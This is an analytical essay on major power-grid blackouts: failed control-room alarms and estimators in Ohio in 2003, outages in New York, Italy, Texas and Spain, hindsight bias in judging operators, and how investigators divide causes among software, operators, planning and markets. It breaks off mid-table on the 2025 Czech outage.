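In 2003 FirstEnergy used GE Harris's XA21 energy management system. It had been in service since 1995 and had its last major update in 1998, and the company had already decided to replace it. On 14 August the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm process then stalled while handling one event, and new readings accumulated until they overflowed the memory set aside for them.

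The table combines the accounts of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force and NERC.

| Time | Failure or repair | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm process stalls | Nobody |
| 14:20 to 14:25 | Several remote terminals in substations fail | IT staff, by automatic page; operators, by telephone |
| 14:41 | Main server fails and its work moves to the backup | IT staff, by automatic page |
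| 14:54 | Backup server fails | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server; alarms stay frozen | IT staff, who think they have fixed it |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating | That operator and IT staff |
| 15:46 to 15:59 | IT staff restart both servers; alarms stay frozen | IT staff and some operators |
| Early on 15 August | A full restart of the whole system clears the fault | |

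The backup server failed because the alarm process moved to it while still stalled. When IT staff restarted the main server, they checked its diagnostics, which listed every process as running. The alarm process was running but stuck in a loop. Investigators found no sign that the IT staff told the control room about the server failures or asked the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

There were other clues that the alarms had failed. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts of load and line flows kept scrolling, but the pens drew straight lines at the last valid value. The alarm printer stayed silent for a period in which it would typically have printed scores of routine alarms. The control room had no map board, a wall display that shows which lines are in service. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the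 alarms stopped, an operator told IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

NERC attributed the stall to errors in the XA21 code. GE later traced it to a race condition, in which two processes could write to the same data at almost the same moment. The corrupted data sent the alarm process into its endless loop. Such bugs are hard to find in testing because they depend on timing. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, but never in this way. Its staff discussed a full restart with the operators that afternoon, but decided against it because the operators did not want to lose more of their screens while the grid was precarious. The staff learned that they needed to restart the whole system only when they called GE late that night.

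The rest of the EMS was still collecting valid readings, so operators who knew the alarms had failed could have found the open breakers by checking their displays. If IT staff had tested the alarms at 15:08, the operators would have learned of the failure about two minutes after the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped and 24 minutes before the next line did.

### The regional coordinator's state estimator

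MISO, the regional coordinator, received FirstEnergy's data and normally ran its own state estimator every five minutes, so it should have been a safeguard. But its state estimator and contingency analysis were still under development, and both were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04.

At 12:12 a line belonging to another utility, Cinergy, tripped. MISO had not yet connected that line's status to its estimator, so the model still had the line in service and produced a large error. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator automatically so he could find the cause. He corrected the line's status by hand and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a contingency analysis by 13:07, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

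MISO discovered this at about 14:40 and switched the trigger back on, but the estimator failed again. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped at 14:02. The line was in the area overseen by PJM, a neighbouring coordinator, and MISO's estimator did not receive its status automatically. MISO had checked a database that grid companies shared, but the line's operator had 24 hours to post the outage there and had not yet done so. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to solve the model with the line in it, until PJM confirmed in a call at about 15:29 that the line was out.

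The Stuart–Atlanta trip contributed to the blackout only by stopping software that could have warned FirstEnergy. It had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid.

MISO also had a tool for monitoring selected lines, but it took its list of outages from the same slow database. NERC found that, with current data, the tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload another line. MISO called FirstEnergy about this at 15:36, four minutes after Hanna–Juniper had tripped. MISO's computers had also received the breaker signals from Harding–Chamberlin, but displayed them as breaker changes without identifying the line. Its staff did not learn that the line was out until the evening.

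### Why operators discounted correct warnings

At 14:32, AEP, a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy to say that the Star–South Canton line had tripped and reclosed. FirstEnergy had no alarm for this and did not pursue it. At 15:19, AEP called again because a technician had confirmed that the relay had operated. FirstEnergy's operator repeated that there was no alarm and therefore no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat the event as a false relay operation, although its own record was correct.

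An example with invented numbers shows how the lack of an alarm can outweigh a correct telephone call. Suppose a caller who reports a line trip is right nine times out of ten, and a working alarm system misses one trip in a thousand. The call alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the line has tripped. The lack of an alarm divides those odds by a thousand, so the chance of a real trip is less than 1%. An operator who trusts the alarms will reasonably conclude that the caller is wrong. But if the alarm system has failed, the lack of an alarm is not evidence, and the chance is still 90%.

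Several callers should change the mind of an operator who still trusts the alarms. With the same numbers, and if the callers' mistakes are independent, the chance of a real trip is about 42% after three calls and 87% after four. FirstEnergy received more than four calls that afternoon, but they described different symptoms. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, for example, and a tree-trimming crew that had seen the contact on Hanna–Juniper named the wrong line, where the operator could see power still flowing.

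PJM's operator also saw old data. While talking to AEP, he saw flow on the Star–South Canton line after it had opened, because his screen showed the state estimate, which lagged behind the raw readings. He had to ask AEP which kind of data he was looking at. If the screen had labelled each value as measured or estimated and shown its age, he would not have needed to ask.

### The south-western United States in 2011

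The blackout of 8 September 2011 began when a 500-kilovolt line belonging to Arizona Public Service tripped, and it involved no software crash like FirstEnergy's. The same line had tripped in July without causing a cascade, but this time some of the redirected power overloaded equipment at the Imperial Irrigation District, a smaller utility in southern California. Two of its transformers at Coachella Valley tripped within 40 seconds, and the whole disturbance lasted 11 minutes.

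According to FERC and NERC (2012), Imperial's contingency analysis showed 44 minutes before the line tripped that losing one of the transformers would raise the load on the other to about 139% of its normal rating, above the 127% at which its relay would trip it. But the software only changed a colour on a page that the operator did not open, and it gave no sound or pop-up message. Starting more generators during those 44 minutes might have kept both transformers in service.

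A louder alarm might not have been enough, because the investigators found no indication that Imperial would have acted on the warning. It usually waited for the first loss before responding. That worked on most days that summer, but on at least one earlier day the load was also too high for it to work, and Imperial was lucky that no transformer tripped.

| Organisation | Condition of its tools | What followed |
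|---|---|---|
| Imperial Irrigation District | Contingency analysis worked, but without audible alarms | The operator missed a warning for 44 minutes |
| Arizona Public Service | Neither state estimator nor contingency analysis in operation | Staff relied on earlier studies that left out the day's combination of generator outages |
| Western Area Power Administration, Lower Colorado region | State estimator stopped solving at 13:59 | For about an hour and a half, staff did not know that possible failures would exceed limits |
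| Regional reliability coordinator | Tools worked, with two operators in each of two offices | Operators struggled with a flood of alarms and telephone calls |

The regional coordinator's own analysis showed the problems that the Western Area Power Administration could no longer see. But Western did not report its software failure, so the coordinator did not know it needed to pass on the warnings. FirstEnergy had not warned MISO in 2003 either, although no specific procedure required it to.

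After the first trip, the coordinator had too many alarms, the opposite of FirstEnergy's problem. The operator on duty had difficulty deciding which to follow, and the colleague who should have been running studies left that work to answer the telephone.

Imperial could monitor only one or two substations beyond its own borders. Its operators saw transformer loads rising but did not know at the time that the Arizona line had tripped. California's system operator could not see Imperial's grid beyond the line connecting them. The coordinator and neighbouring companies had left Imperial's 92-kilovolt network out of their studies because the reliability rules generally covered only equipment above 100 kilovolts. About 12% of the tripped line's power, or 168 megawatts, moved onto that network.

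Even a contingency analysis that runs on time can be wrong. The coordinator's real-time model gave the Coachella Valley transformers half the impedance that the planning model did, which changed their calculated load by about 16%. FERC and NERC did not check all the other values in the models, but said this discrepancy cast doubt on them.

### How often control software fails now

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 reported losses of energy management system (EMS) functions in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 is still downward. In 27 of them, a control centre completely lost its ability to monitor or to control the grid. In another ten, it lost its state estimator or contingency analysis. None caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer supply. The *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, the western grid's reliability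 body, lists three such events in the last quarter of 2025.

The average EMS outage between 2020 and 2024 lasted 77 minutes, more than twice the half hour that operators have to restore N-1 security. NERC calculates that EMS software was available 99.992% of the time, which means about 42 minutes of outage per system per year. Actual availability was probably lower, because NERC counts only outages that last at least 30 minutes and that someone notices and reports. A failure like FirstEnergy's could go unnoticed, and so uncounted, if the grid was quiet that day.

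Some recent failures had mundane causes. One control centre lost all monitoring and control after staff replaced a failed satellite clock and set up the time source incorrectly. Others lost their connection to an EMS at another site, sometimes because a licence for the encrypted link had expired. Errors in modelling neighbouring grids were the main contributor to the ten losses of state estimation or contingency analysis in 2024. Companies have expanded their models to cover more of their neighbours' equipment, as the 2011 inquiry recommended, so they now have more outside data to keep correct. RTO Insider's *Lessons Learned* describes a NERC report on antivirus software that made a utility's essential systems unusable.

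### Designing for silent failures

FirstEnergy's computers paged IT staff when a server failed, but nothing checked the alarm process. A simple check that sent an artificial alarm every minute and warned the operators if it did not arrive would have found the fault by about 14:16, roughly 50 minutes before the first important line tripped. The check has to test whether alarms reach the operator, because the diagnostics that staff checked at 15:08 correctly showed that the process was running. In slides on a more recent loss of monitoring, PJM (2025) recommends similar regular signals, called heartbeats, between control systems.

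A backup protects against a fault only if it doesn't share the fault. FirstEnergy's second server took over the same stalled process, so for 13 minutes it only appeared to provide cover. Communication links can have a similar weakness. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a company that had moved circuits from its microwave path to its fibre-optic path during planned work. The fibre path then failed, and both sets of circuits were lost. A map board fed directly from substations is more independent than a second copy of the EMS, though it costs more to maintain and shows less.

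A neighbouring control room can give independent help only if its tools are running and both sides know when they are not. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarms and MISO's state estimator were out at the same time, and neither control room had warned the other.

Repairs also need an end-to-end test. Before IT staff at FirstEnergy closed the job, an operator could have confirmed that a test alarm arrived. At MISO, the analyst could have waited five minutes to see whether the next automatic run happened. Both checks would have been quick. Switching between servers still causes trouble, and NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces a new lesson on a "SCADA Failover Event".

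### Technical or organisational failure

Both NERC and the 2011 report treat software failures mainly as organisational problems. NERC lists five causes of FirstEnergy's failure to understand its grid, and the coding error is not among them. The causes are that the company had no way to detect failed alarms, its IT staff did not tell the operators, it did not test adequately after the restart, it had no other overview of the grid, and it did not run contingency analysis regularly. The 2011 report recommends that companies keep their tools working and run them often enough, and raises doubts about whether the coordinator had enough staff.

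The main argument for focusing on procedures is that every complex program has bugs, and good procedures can keep one from staying hidden for 88 minutes. The weakness is that this focus puts little pressure on the software's maker. Better procedures at FirstEnergy would not have removed the fault, which could have affected any other control room using the same release.

It is also hard to know how much working alarms would have helped. FirstEnergy's automatic contingency analysis had caused trouble since 1995, so staff ran the tool by hand when they thought they needed it. The alarms were still working when the Eastlake 5 generator tripped at 13:31, and nobody ran an analysis then either.

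## Judging operators' decisions without hindsight

Once investigators know what the control-room screens showed, they can judge how the operators used that information. But they also know that the grid collapsed, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

### The hindsight experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on this effect with students in Israel. In the first, several hundred students read passages of about 150 words on little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a last sentence saying how the event had ended. Most of these endings were false.

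On average, students who read only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across the events, reading an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory rated the importance of British officers learning caution after early defeats at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurka victory.

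Fischhoff then asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not read it. In the last experiment, students guessed how others who had not been told the outcome had answered, and those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Investigators make a similar judgment when they work out what an operator could have expected.

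*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication record kept by the open-science group FORRT, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures. Fifty years of other research has found hindsight bias in many settings, so the effect is probably real. But its size among students reading history is weak evidence of how much it distorts an engineer's reading of a fault record. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it, so investigators need a procedure to counter it.

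### Reviewing one decision at a time

Accident researchers have a rule, often called local rationality, that reviewers should judge an action by what the person knew and could do at that moment. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes David Woods and colleagues, who warn that reviewers who know the outcome tend to miss the uncertainty and competing demands that people faced. To apply the rule to a blackout, investigators can choose one decision and one minute, and write down four things before discussing whether the decision was right:

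- Information: what the screens, alarms and callers had told the operator by then, including anything false, and what another available display would have shown.
- Options: the actions that the operator could have completed in time with the equipment and staff at hand.
- Orders: the procedures and limits in force, and any instructions from people with authority.
- Cost of being wrong: the harm from acting when there was no need, and the harm from not acting when there was.

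Suppose that cutting off some customers does harm *c*, a collapse does harm *L*, and the operator has reason to put the probability of a collapse at *p*. If the cut would prevent the collapse, it is worth making when *p* is greater than *c* / *L*. Reviewers have to estimate all three values from what people knew at the time.

### New York, 1977

At 20:37 and again at 20:55 on 13 July 1977, lightning struck lines bringing power towards New York City. Con Edison, the city's electricity company, lost a nuclear unit after the first strike and its last link to the north-west after the second. The remaining lines took over the flow, and one of them, feeder 80, was carrying 1,356 megawatts, a third more than the 1,016 it could safely carry in a short emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reconstructed what followed, partly from recorded telephone calls.

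| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:55:53 | Second lightning strike |
| 20:57 | Dispatcher at the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's utilities, advises Con Edison's operator to shed load |
| 20:59 | Dispatcher asks for about 400 MW |
| 21:08 | Operator learns that the north-western link is open |
| 21:14 | Operator starts to reduce voltage by 5% |
| 21:19 | The line supplying feeder 80 trips, probably after sagging into a tree |
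| 21:20 | Operator's supervisor orders load shedding |
| 21:24 | Operator tries to shed load, without effect |
| 21:29 | The last links to neighbouring grids trip |
| 21:36 | The city's grid is dead |

The operator read the load on feeder 80 aloud over the telephone, so he knew about the overload. Company procedure gave him five minutes to reduce the load. He did not know that the north-western link was open. The tapes suggest that he thought it was connected but idle, while the dispatcher knew it was open and assumed that the operator knew too.

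His options were poor. Crews for some gas turbines had gone home, and nobody had told him that maintenance staff were working on others. FERC concluded that reserve generation could not have helped much in the time available. His only other options were to disconnect customers in the city or ask the neighbouring Long Island utility to disconnect some of its own.

The dispatcher was asking for a cut of 400 megawatts out of a load of about 6,100. An hour-long cut would have meant 400 megawatt-hours of lost electricity. A collapse lasting about 14 hours, as New York's previous blackout had in 1965, would have meant about 85,000. Counting only lost electricity, the cut was worth making if the chance of a collapse was above about 0.5%. With a main line a third over its emergency rating, the chance was clearly higher than that.

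FERC's main criticism of the operator, that he failed to shed load promptly, holds up without hindsight. By 21:01, 18 minutes before the next line tripped, his five minutes were over and the dispatcher had asked him twice to shed load.

There are some good arguments in the operator's defence. The dispatcher mostly gave advice, and FERC recommended clearer lines of authority and terminology between the company and the pool. The operator's supervisor, Charlie Durkin, also hesitated. From home, he realised within a minute that something was wrong with the north-western link, but he ordered only a 5% voltage reduction, which slightly lowers the power that every customer draws. This saved about 150 megawatts, and the shortfall was about 1,200. Since two people at the same company chose the milder measure, the company had probably not prepared its staff to cut customers off. FERC found that the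 company did not regularly test whether operators could still handle an emergency.

The controls also caused trouble. When the operator finally tried to shed load, he complained that the breakers would not trip. FERC thought he had probably turned a master switch to "Frequency Control" instead of "Trip/Reclose". It recommended a simpler scheme in which two buttons would disconnect large blocks of customers.

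Con Edison had also expected automatic load shedding to prevent a citywide blackout. *Con Ed tells how it happened*, a summary of the company's first account, says the system should have done so. When the last links tripped, the city was short of 1,699 megawatts, or 28% of its load, and relays disconnected enough customers to stop the frequency falling. But disconnecting them also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, while the city's long underground cables kept producing it. The voltage rose to about 11.5% above normal in places, and a generator carrying 844 megawatts tripped. The remaining generators shut down within minutes. The company later admitted it had relied too much on load shedding. If the operator shared its confidence, he would have underestimated the danger of delay.

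Time's *The Blackout* quotes the mayor, Abraham Beame, accusing Con Edison of "gross negligence" before any investigation had reported. According to Time's *Will the utility see the light?*, the Federal Power Commission's interim report criticised the design of the network and its protection as well as the late load shedding. After a longer investigation, the staff of its successor, FERC, put more weight on operating failures and less on equipment. In 1981 New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding of gross negligence against the company, which matched Beame's accusation, although he had been guessing when he made it.

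### Ohio 2003: operators who did not know

FirstEnergy's operators also failed to shed load in time, but they had no working alarms, so judging them by what they knew gives a different result. As far as they could tell at 15:15, the probability of a collapse was close to zero, and disconnecting 500 megawatts of customers would have looked reckless.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force took account of hindsight by listing the failures to act separately from the other causes and treating them as results of those causes, mainly missing information. In its covering letter to the two governments, it wrote that the blackout "could have been prevented". The companies could have prevented it by trimming trees and checking their alarms, but that does not mean the people on shift could have prevented it with what they knew. Criticising the operators for dismissing telephone warnings is fairer,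 because they had that information.

### Side effects in Iberia and Curaçao

Operators sometimes solve the immediate problem and worsen another. In Spain on 28 April 2025, power and voltage swung at 0.63 cycles per second from 12:03 to 12:08, and at 0.2 cycles per second from 12:19 to 12:22. The slower swing is a known pattern in which large parts of the European grid move against each other. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. According to Power Magazine, these measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because they left the lines more lightly loaded.

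The information available at the time supported the decision. Operators could see the swings, and a growing oscillation can trip lines and split a grid. Voltages were within Spain's limits, and by 12:30 they were falling. The operators could have predicted that the voltage would rise, since lightly loaded lines are well known to raise it. They had much less reason to expect that plants would trip at voltages they were supposed to withstand.

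The European panel concluded that the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout, although the oscillations and the measures taken to damp them affected the conditions in which it began. It is therefore fairer to ask how well the control room compensated for the higher voltage afterwards than to criticise it for damping the oscillations.

On 27 August 2025, wind generation in Curaçao changed sharply, and units at the Dokweg power station raised their output in response. Five times in a row, one unit reached its temperature limit and automatically cut its output. An operator then switched that unit from droop mode, in which a generator adjusts its output as the grid's frequency changes, to a constant output.

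Reviewers from the engineering firm Laborelec called the switch understandable, Curaçao Chronicle reports. But it also put the unit into constant power factor mode with an inadequate reactive power setting, so the unit stopped supporting the voltage and worsened the reactive power balance. The whole island lost power. The operator at Dokweg would have needed to know the machine's internal control logic to predict this, whereas Spanish operators could predict the side effect of their measures from general principles. The reviewers counted that logic and the unclear procedure for changing modes as major contributors. The utility, Aqualectra, has since changed both, and operators can now see the new procedure at the station.

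The reviewers also found that carrying out the recommendations of DNV, the firm that first investigated, would have prevented the blackout. DNV wrote them after the event, so the finding shows that they address the right problem, but not that Aqualectra should have thought of them earlier.

### Decisions that saved a grid

Inquiries study collapses, so they record fewer of the decisions that prevented one. The best comparison comes from the western North American grid in July 1996. On 2 July, voltage collapsed in Idaho less than a minute after a line touched a tree. Almost the same sequence began at 14:03 the next day, but when the voltage around Boise started to fall, operators at Idaho Power disconnected customers by hand over about two minutes. The decline stopped, and the grid was back to normal within an hour, according to the Western Systems Coordinating Council.

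Idaho Power's operators had an advantage over New York's operator because they had seen the day before where such a sequence could lead. They also had more time, since the voltage must have fallen more slowly than on 2 July. Without a counterfactual simulation, nobody can be sure that the grid would have collapsed again if they had not cut power. The decision was still sound, because a brief outage around one city would have done little harm compared with the previous day's blackout, which affected 2 million customers.

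Texas was a harder case. At about 01:20 on 15 February 2021, with power stations failing in extreme cold, the state's system operator, ERCOT, ordered local grid companies to disconnect 1,000 megawatts. Generators kept tripping and the frequency kept falling, so ERCOT's operators ordered more cuts, bringing the total to roughly 10,500 megawatts by about 02:00. The frequency recovered a little over four and a half minutes before more generators would have disconnected.

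These operators had clear information. Every control room could see the frequency, and their emergency procedures called for shedding load at that stage. Acting did much more harm than in Idaho. The cuts grew to about 20,000 megawatts, many homes stayed without heat for days, and more than 200 people died in the storm and its aftermath. Some of the disconnected customers were gas facilities that supplied power stations. But a total collapse would have cut off everyone in the same cold, and engineers would then have had to restart the whole grid. The decision would have been right even if the grid had collapsed anyway, because the outcome doesn't determine whether a decision was good.

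Two people outside Con Edison also made good decisions on the night of the 1977 blackout. At 21:22 the operator of the Long Island utility, with the dispatcher's approval, opened the link through which it was sending 520 megawatts to the city. The two had been unable to reach Con Edison's operator for 15 minutes, and he had shed no load. FERC called the decision "prudent, according to the information available at the time". Its later analysis showed that opening a different link would have kept some power flowing to the city, but only if Con Edison had shed at least 600 megawatts within minutes. FERC used this analysis to explain how the grid behaved and did not criticise either person on the basis of it.

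The other was a New York subway operator who had been on duty during the 1965 blackout. He noticed similar power swings and held trains in their stations. Only two trains were stranded, whereas the 1965 blackout trapped 800,000 commuters, according to PBS's *Charlie Durkin, Con Edison Operator*. Holding trains for a false alarm would have delayed passengers by only a few minutes, so he could act on a suspicion. Durkin told this story in an interview for a 2015 documentary, and people's memories of what they foresaw should be treated with some caution. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

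### Why operators hesitate to cut customers off

Shedding load causes certain and visible harm, and it is clear who ordered it. If it prevents a blackout, the operator may have to defend the decision without being able to prove that it was needed. The Task Force recommended that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation.

Operators also hope that a milder measure will work in time. In New York, the operator told the dispatcher that he was getting turbines started, and he once proposed disconnecting feeder 80, which would have overloaded the other lines further. Passing the decision upwards also delays it. Con Edison's procedures allowed the operator to call his supervisor but did not require it. The operator spent most of the 12 minutes before the 21:19 trip describing the grid to Durkin, while other control rooms were trying to reach him.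 FERC concluded that when lines are above their emergency ratings, the person on duty must be able to make the decision.

### Excuses and accountability

A weakness of local rationality is that if reviewers accept everything an operator believed, almost any decision looks sensible and nobody is accountable for mistaken beliefs. Companies would then have less reason to train staff, and operators would have less reason to check a display or take a caller seriously.

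A review can avoid most hindsight bias by considering the orders in force and the displays the operator could have checked. New York's operator had a five-minute rule and a clear overload reading, so his ignorance of the open link does not excuse him. In Curaçao the procedure was unclear, and the review found the operator's action understandable. European aviation law makes a similar distinction, called "just culture", which protects staff whose actions fit their training and experience but not those who are grossly negligent.

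Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to attack people for mistakes in fallible systems without also admitting the fallibility and improving the system. In 1978, FERC's staff criticised the operator but also found "undue complacency at all levels of the company". The city and state inquiries proposed larger changes. The city wanted public officials to appoint some of Con Edison's directors, and the state wanted an eventual public takeover of the transmission grid. FERC's staff thought neither was necessary for reliability, and suggested that the government consider licensing the operators of major grids.

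## Dividing the causes among protection, software, operators, planning and markets

Investigators rarely blame only the operators. FERC's staff blamed both the operators and Con Edison for the 1977 blackout, and most inquiries find a wider range of causes. How investigators divide the causes depends partly on what they count as a cause.

### Triggers and conditions

A trigger, such as a lightning strike or a broken wire, starts the sequence of events. A necessary condition is one without which the blackout would not have happened, if everything else that day had stayed the same. A background condition made the blackout more likely or larger, but the grid might have failed without it.

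Strictly, the trigger is a necessary condition too, but investigators set it apart because a secure grid should survive it.

In South Australia in 2016, a storm brought down transmission lines, and the faults caused repeated voltage dips. Several wind farms then cut their output because of a protection setting that the system operator did not know about. The operator's modelling indicated that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria without that loss of generation, so the storm was the trigger and the setting was a necessary condition. The small number of conventional generators running was at least a background condition, since it let the frequency fall too fast for load shedding. Depending on how far back they trace the causes, people can blame the weather for the storm, the wind farms or the operator that had never asked about the setting, or planners or energy policy for the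 generation mix, and still have their facts right.

A cascade usually has many necessary conditions, and the test does not rank them. It also works badly when either of two problems would have been enough on its own. In Ohio in 2003, the Star–South Canton line opened three times because of trees. The Task Force therefore doubted that reducing the line's load would have kept it in service, but this does not show that the load was harmless.

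### The four cause groups of 2003

The Task Force started from a dictionary definition of a cause, "something that produces an effect, result, or consequence", and narrowed it by looking for organisations whose duty was to anticipate a problem and prepare for it. For example, it counted as causes the company policies and poor voltage management that had led to a shortage of reactive power in northeastern Ohio, but not the shortage itself.

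| Group | Finding | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the Cleveland–Akron area was | Planning |
| 2 | FirstEnergy did not recognise that its grid was deteriorating | Software, and the procedures around it |
| 3 | FirstEnergy did not keep trees away from its lines | Planning |
| 4 | The regional coordinators did not give effective diagnostic help | Software and coordination |

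The investigators added Group 1 after the interim report, when they had studied voltage more closely. FirstEnergy allowed voltage to drop to 90% of nominal, while most of its neighbours, and its predecessor company in the 1990s, allowed no lower than 95%. It had also taken four or five capacitor banks out of service for routine inspection in August, when it needed them most, and had not told its neighbours.

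Investigators found that at 15:05 the Cleveland area's generators had 688 megavars of reactive power in reserve, and the Perry nuclear unit alone could supply 660. Capacitors and lines supply reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, so a 5% drop in voltage cuts their output by about 10%. Around Cleveland, such a drop would have removed 330 megavars, and the lines would have consumed about 250 more. The grid was N-1 secure at the time, but the Task Force considered that the area would have been precariously short of reactive power without Perry.

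None of the four groups is about operators' decisions, which the investigators listed separately.

### Whether power trading was a cause

Several commentators blamed the 2003 blackout on long-distance power trading, which had grown since the United States opened its wholesale markets. The investigators tested this by combining records of the day's transactions with their model of the grid. They separated out the trades in which FirstEnergy was neither buyer nor seller.

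At 15:05 those trades accounted for 10% of the load on the lines around Cleveland and Akron. The share was highest on the Star–South Canton line, at 18%, or 148 megawatts. After that line tripped, cancelling all the trades would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line by only 59 megawatts, or 4%. Transfers that day were also within the range seen earlier that summer. The Task Force concluded that the flows were "neither a cause nor a contributing factor".

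That is strong evidence about other companies' trades on that afternoon, but it covers less than the wording suggests. The area was importing about 3,900 megawatts to meet 6,715 megawatts of demand. The investigators counted power from FirstEnergy's own plants in Pennsylvania as local supply, which is reasonable because the company would have used those plants even without a market. The simulation therefore cannot show that depending on distant power was harmless. The Task Force found that the pattern of flows affected the path and speed of the cascade after the first four lines were out of service. It also noted that US peak demand had grown by 26% between 1986 and 2002, while the transmission grid had grown little apart from connections to new power stations.

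Swiss officials reached the opposite conclusion about the Italian blackout, which happened six weeks later. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations throughout Europe* (2003) traces the blackout to an "unresolved conflict" between trading interests and the requirements of safe operation. According to Swissinfo's *Italian blackout sparked by insufficient control*, the office accepted that a line failure had triggered the blackout and that the Swiss side had reacted slowly, but it considered weak market regulation the underlying cause.

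The American and Swiss findings are compatible because they concern different lines. The critical lines in Ohio mostly carried power to local customers. The Swiss lines were carrying power towards Italy, and the second one would not have overloaded if the import had been small enough, so trade was a necessary condition for the Italian blackout. UCTE's *Annual Report 2003* states that Italy's 300-megawatt cut only brought its imports back close to the agreed schedule, and the lines were still overloaded. This supports the Swiss case because it means that even the agreed trade was too much once one line was out.

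The operators' association chose other necessary conditions as the causes. Modern Power Systems (2004) reports that it named two primary causes, the loss of the first line after a failed attempt to reconnect it and the slow reaction of Swiss operators. Swissinfo adds that the association accused the operators of not realising that the grid could stand the overload for only 15 minutes. Both views are defensible. Heavy imports were routine and operators had a way to reduce them, so it is more natural to stop tracing the causes at the slow reaction. The Swiss office, however, was looking for a rule that would keep operators out of that situation.

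Their mandates also differed. The Italian regulator's inquiry set out to "attribute responsibility" (AEEG, 2004). When the Italian and French regulators criticised the Swiss report, the Swiss Federal Office of Energy replied in *Blackout in Italy* (2003) that it was only proposing measures for security of supply, not trying to blame anyone. This position suited the Swiss government, since the other inquiries were blaming Swiss operators.

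The International Energy Agency reviewed the large blackouts of 2003 and 2004 in *Learning from the Blackouts* (2005) and took a middle position. It argued that trade had made flows larger and less predictable and had divided responsibility among more companies, while operating practices and legal duties had not kept up. It did not blame competition itself. On this view, trading is a background condition, and the failure to adapt to it counts as a planning failure.

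### Market rules in California, Texas and Spain

Market rules can also contribute by hiding a shortage or by failing to pay for something the grid needs.

In August 2020, California's system operator ordered rotating outages on two evenings. The *Final Root Cause Analysis*, published in January 2021 by the operator and the state's two energy agencies, named three factors: extreme heat; planning targets that had not kept pace with demand in the early evening, when solar output fades; and day-ahead market practices that made the shortage worse.

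As an invented example of the market problem, suppose that demand will be 46,000 megawatts, but suppliers book only 43,000 the day before. If 45,000 megawatts of generation is on offer, there appear to be 2,000 to spare, and the market lets exporters buy them. That evening the state is 3,000 megawatts short, and the exports account for 2,000 of that. Without them it would still be 1,000 short, so the market rule contributed to the shortage, but the planning failure was the main cause. Although all three bodies were reviewing their own rules, they criticized them.

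After the Texas blackout of February 2021, the debate extended to market design. Texas paid generators only for the energy they sold, not for being available, and relied on shortage prices of up to $9,000 a megawatt-hour to get owners to invest. Critics argued that this left too little reserve and gave owners too little reason to prepare for cold. Defenders answered that Texas had enough power stations on paper, and that a payment for availability would have gone to the same plants that froze. The federal inquiry concentrated on equipment and attributed about three-quarters of the unplanned generator failures to freezing or fuel problems.

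Prices alone do not settle the argument for either side. A 100-megawatt plant that ran through 70 hours at $9,000 per megawatt-hour would have earned $63 million. If such a freeze came once in ten years, an owner could expect roughly $6 million a year from being ready for it, enough to pay for a lot of insulation. Yet many owners had not prepared, although a similar freeze had caused outages in 2011. Either they gave rare events too little weight, or they could not count on getting fuel. During the emergency, the price was so high that any plant not running was almost certainly unable to run.

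Much of the later argument was about money. The regulator ordered the wholesale price raised to the cap during the outages, and ERCOT kept it there for more than a day after they ended. The market's independent monitor first estimated that this delay cost $16 billion. These pricing decisions affected who paid for the blackout but did not cause it.

Two of ENTSO-E's findings on the 2025 blackout in Spain relate to the market. Conventional power stations faced no economic consequence when their reactive output missed the target. Plants on a fixed power factor also changed their output very quickly, and where no limit on ramping applied, the effect on voltage was sometimes comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment. Sales schedules are a plausible explanation for these rapid changes, because a plant following one has no reason to change its output gradually unless a rule requires it.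 But ENTSO-E's slides do not establish that schedules caused them.

Besides the market findings, ENTSO-E (2026) describes a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid output reductions and generator disconnections. The panel's general lesson was that market mechanisms must respect the grid's physical limits. Enlit World reports that the panel wants authorities to check regularly that the rules still match technical needs and market conditions.

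### The Czech outage of July 2025, category by category

On 4 July 2025, part of the Czech Republic, including Prague, lost power. The outage affected about a million customers and cut the country's consumption by 28%. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) gives the load on V208, a 220-kilovolt line that became critical after a larger line, V411, failed.

| Time | Event | Load on V208 |
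|---|---|---|
| Just before 11:51 | Contingency analysis of losing V411 | 98.2% (forecast) |
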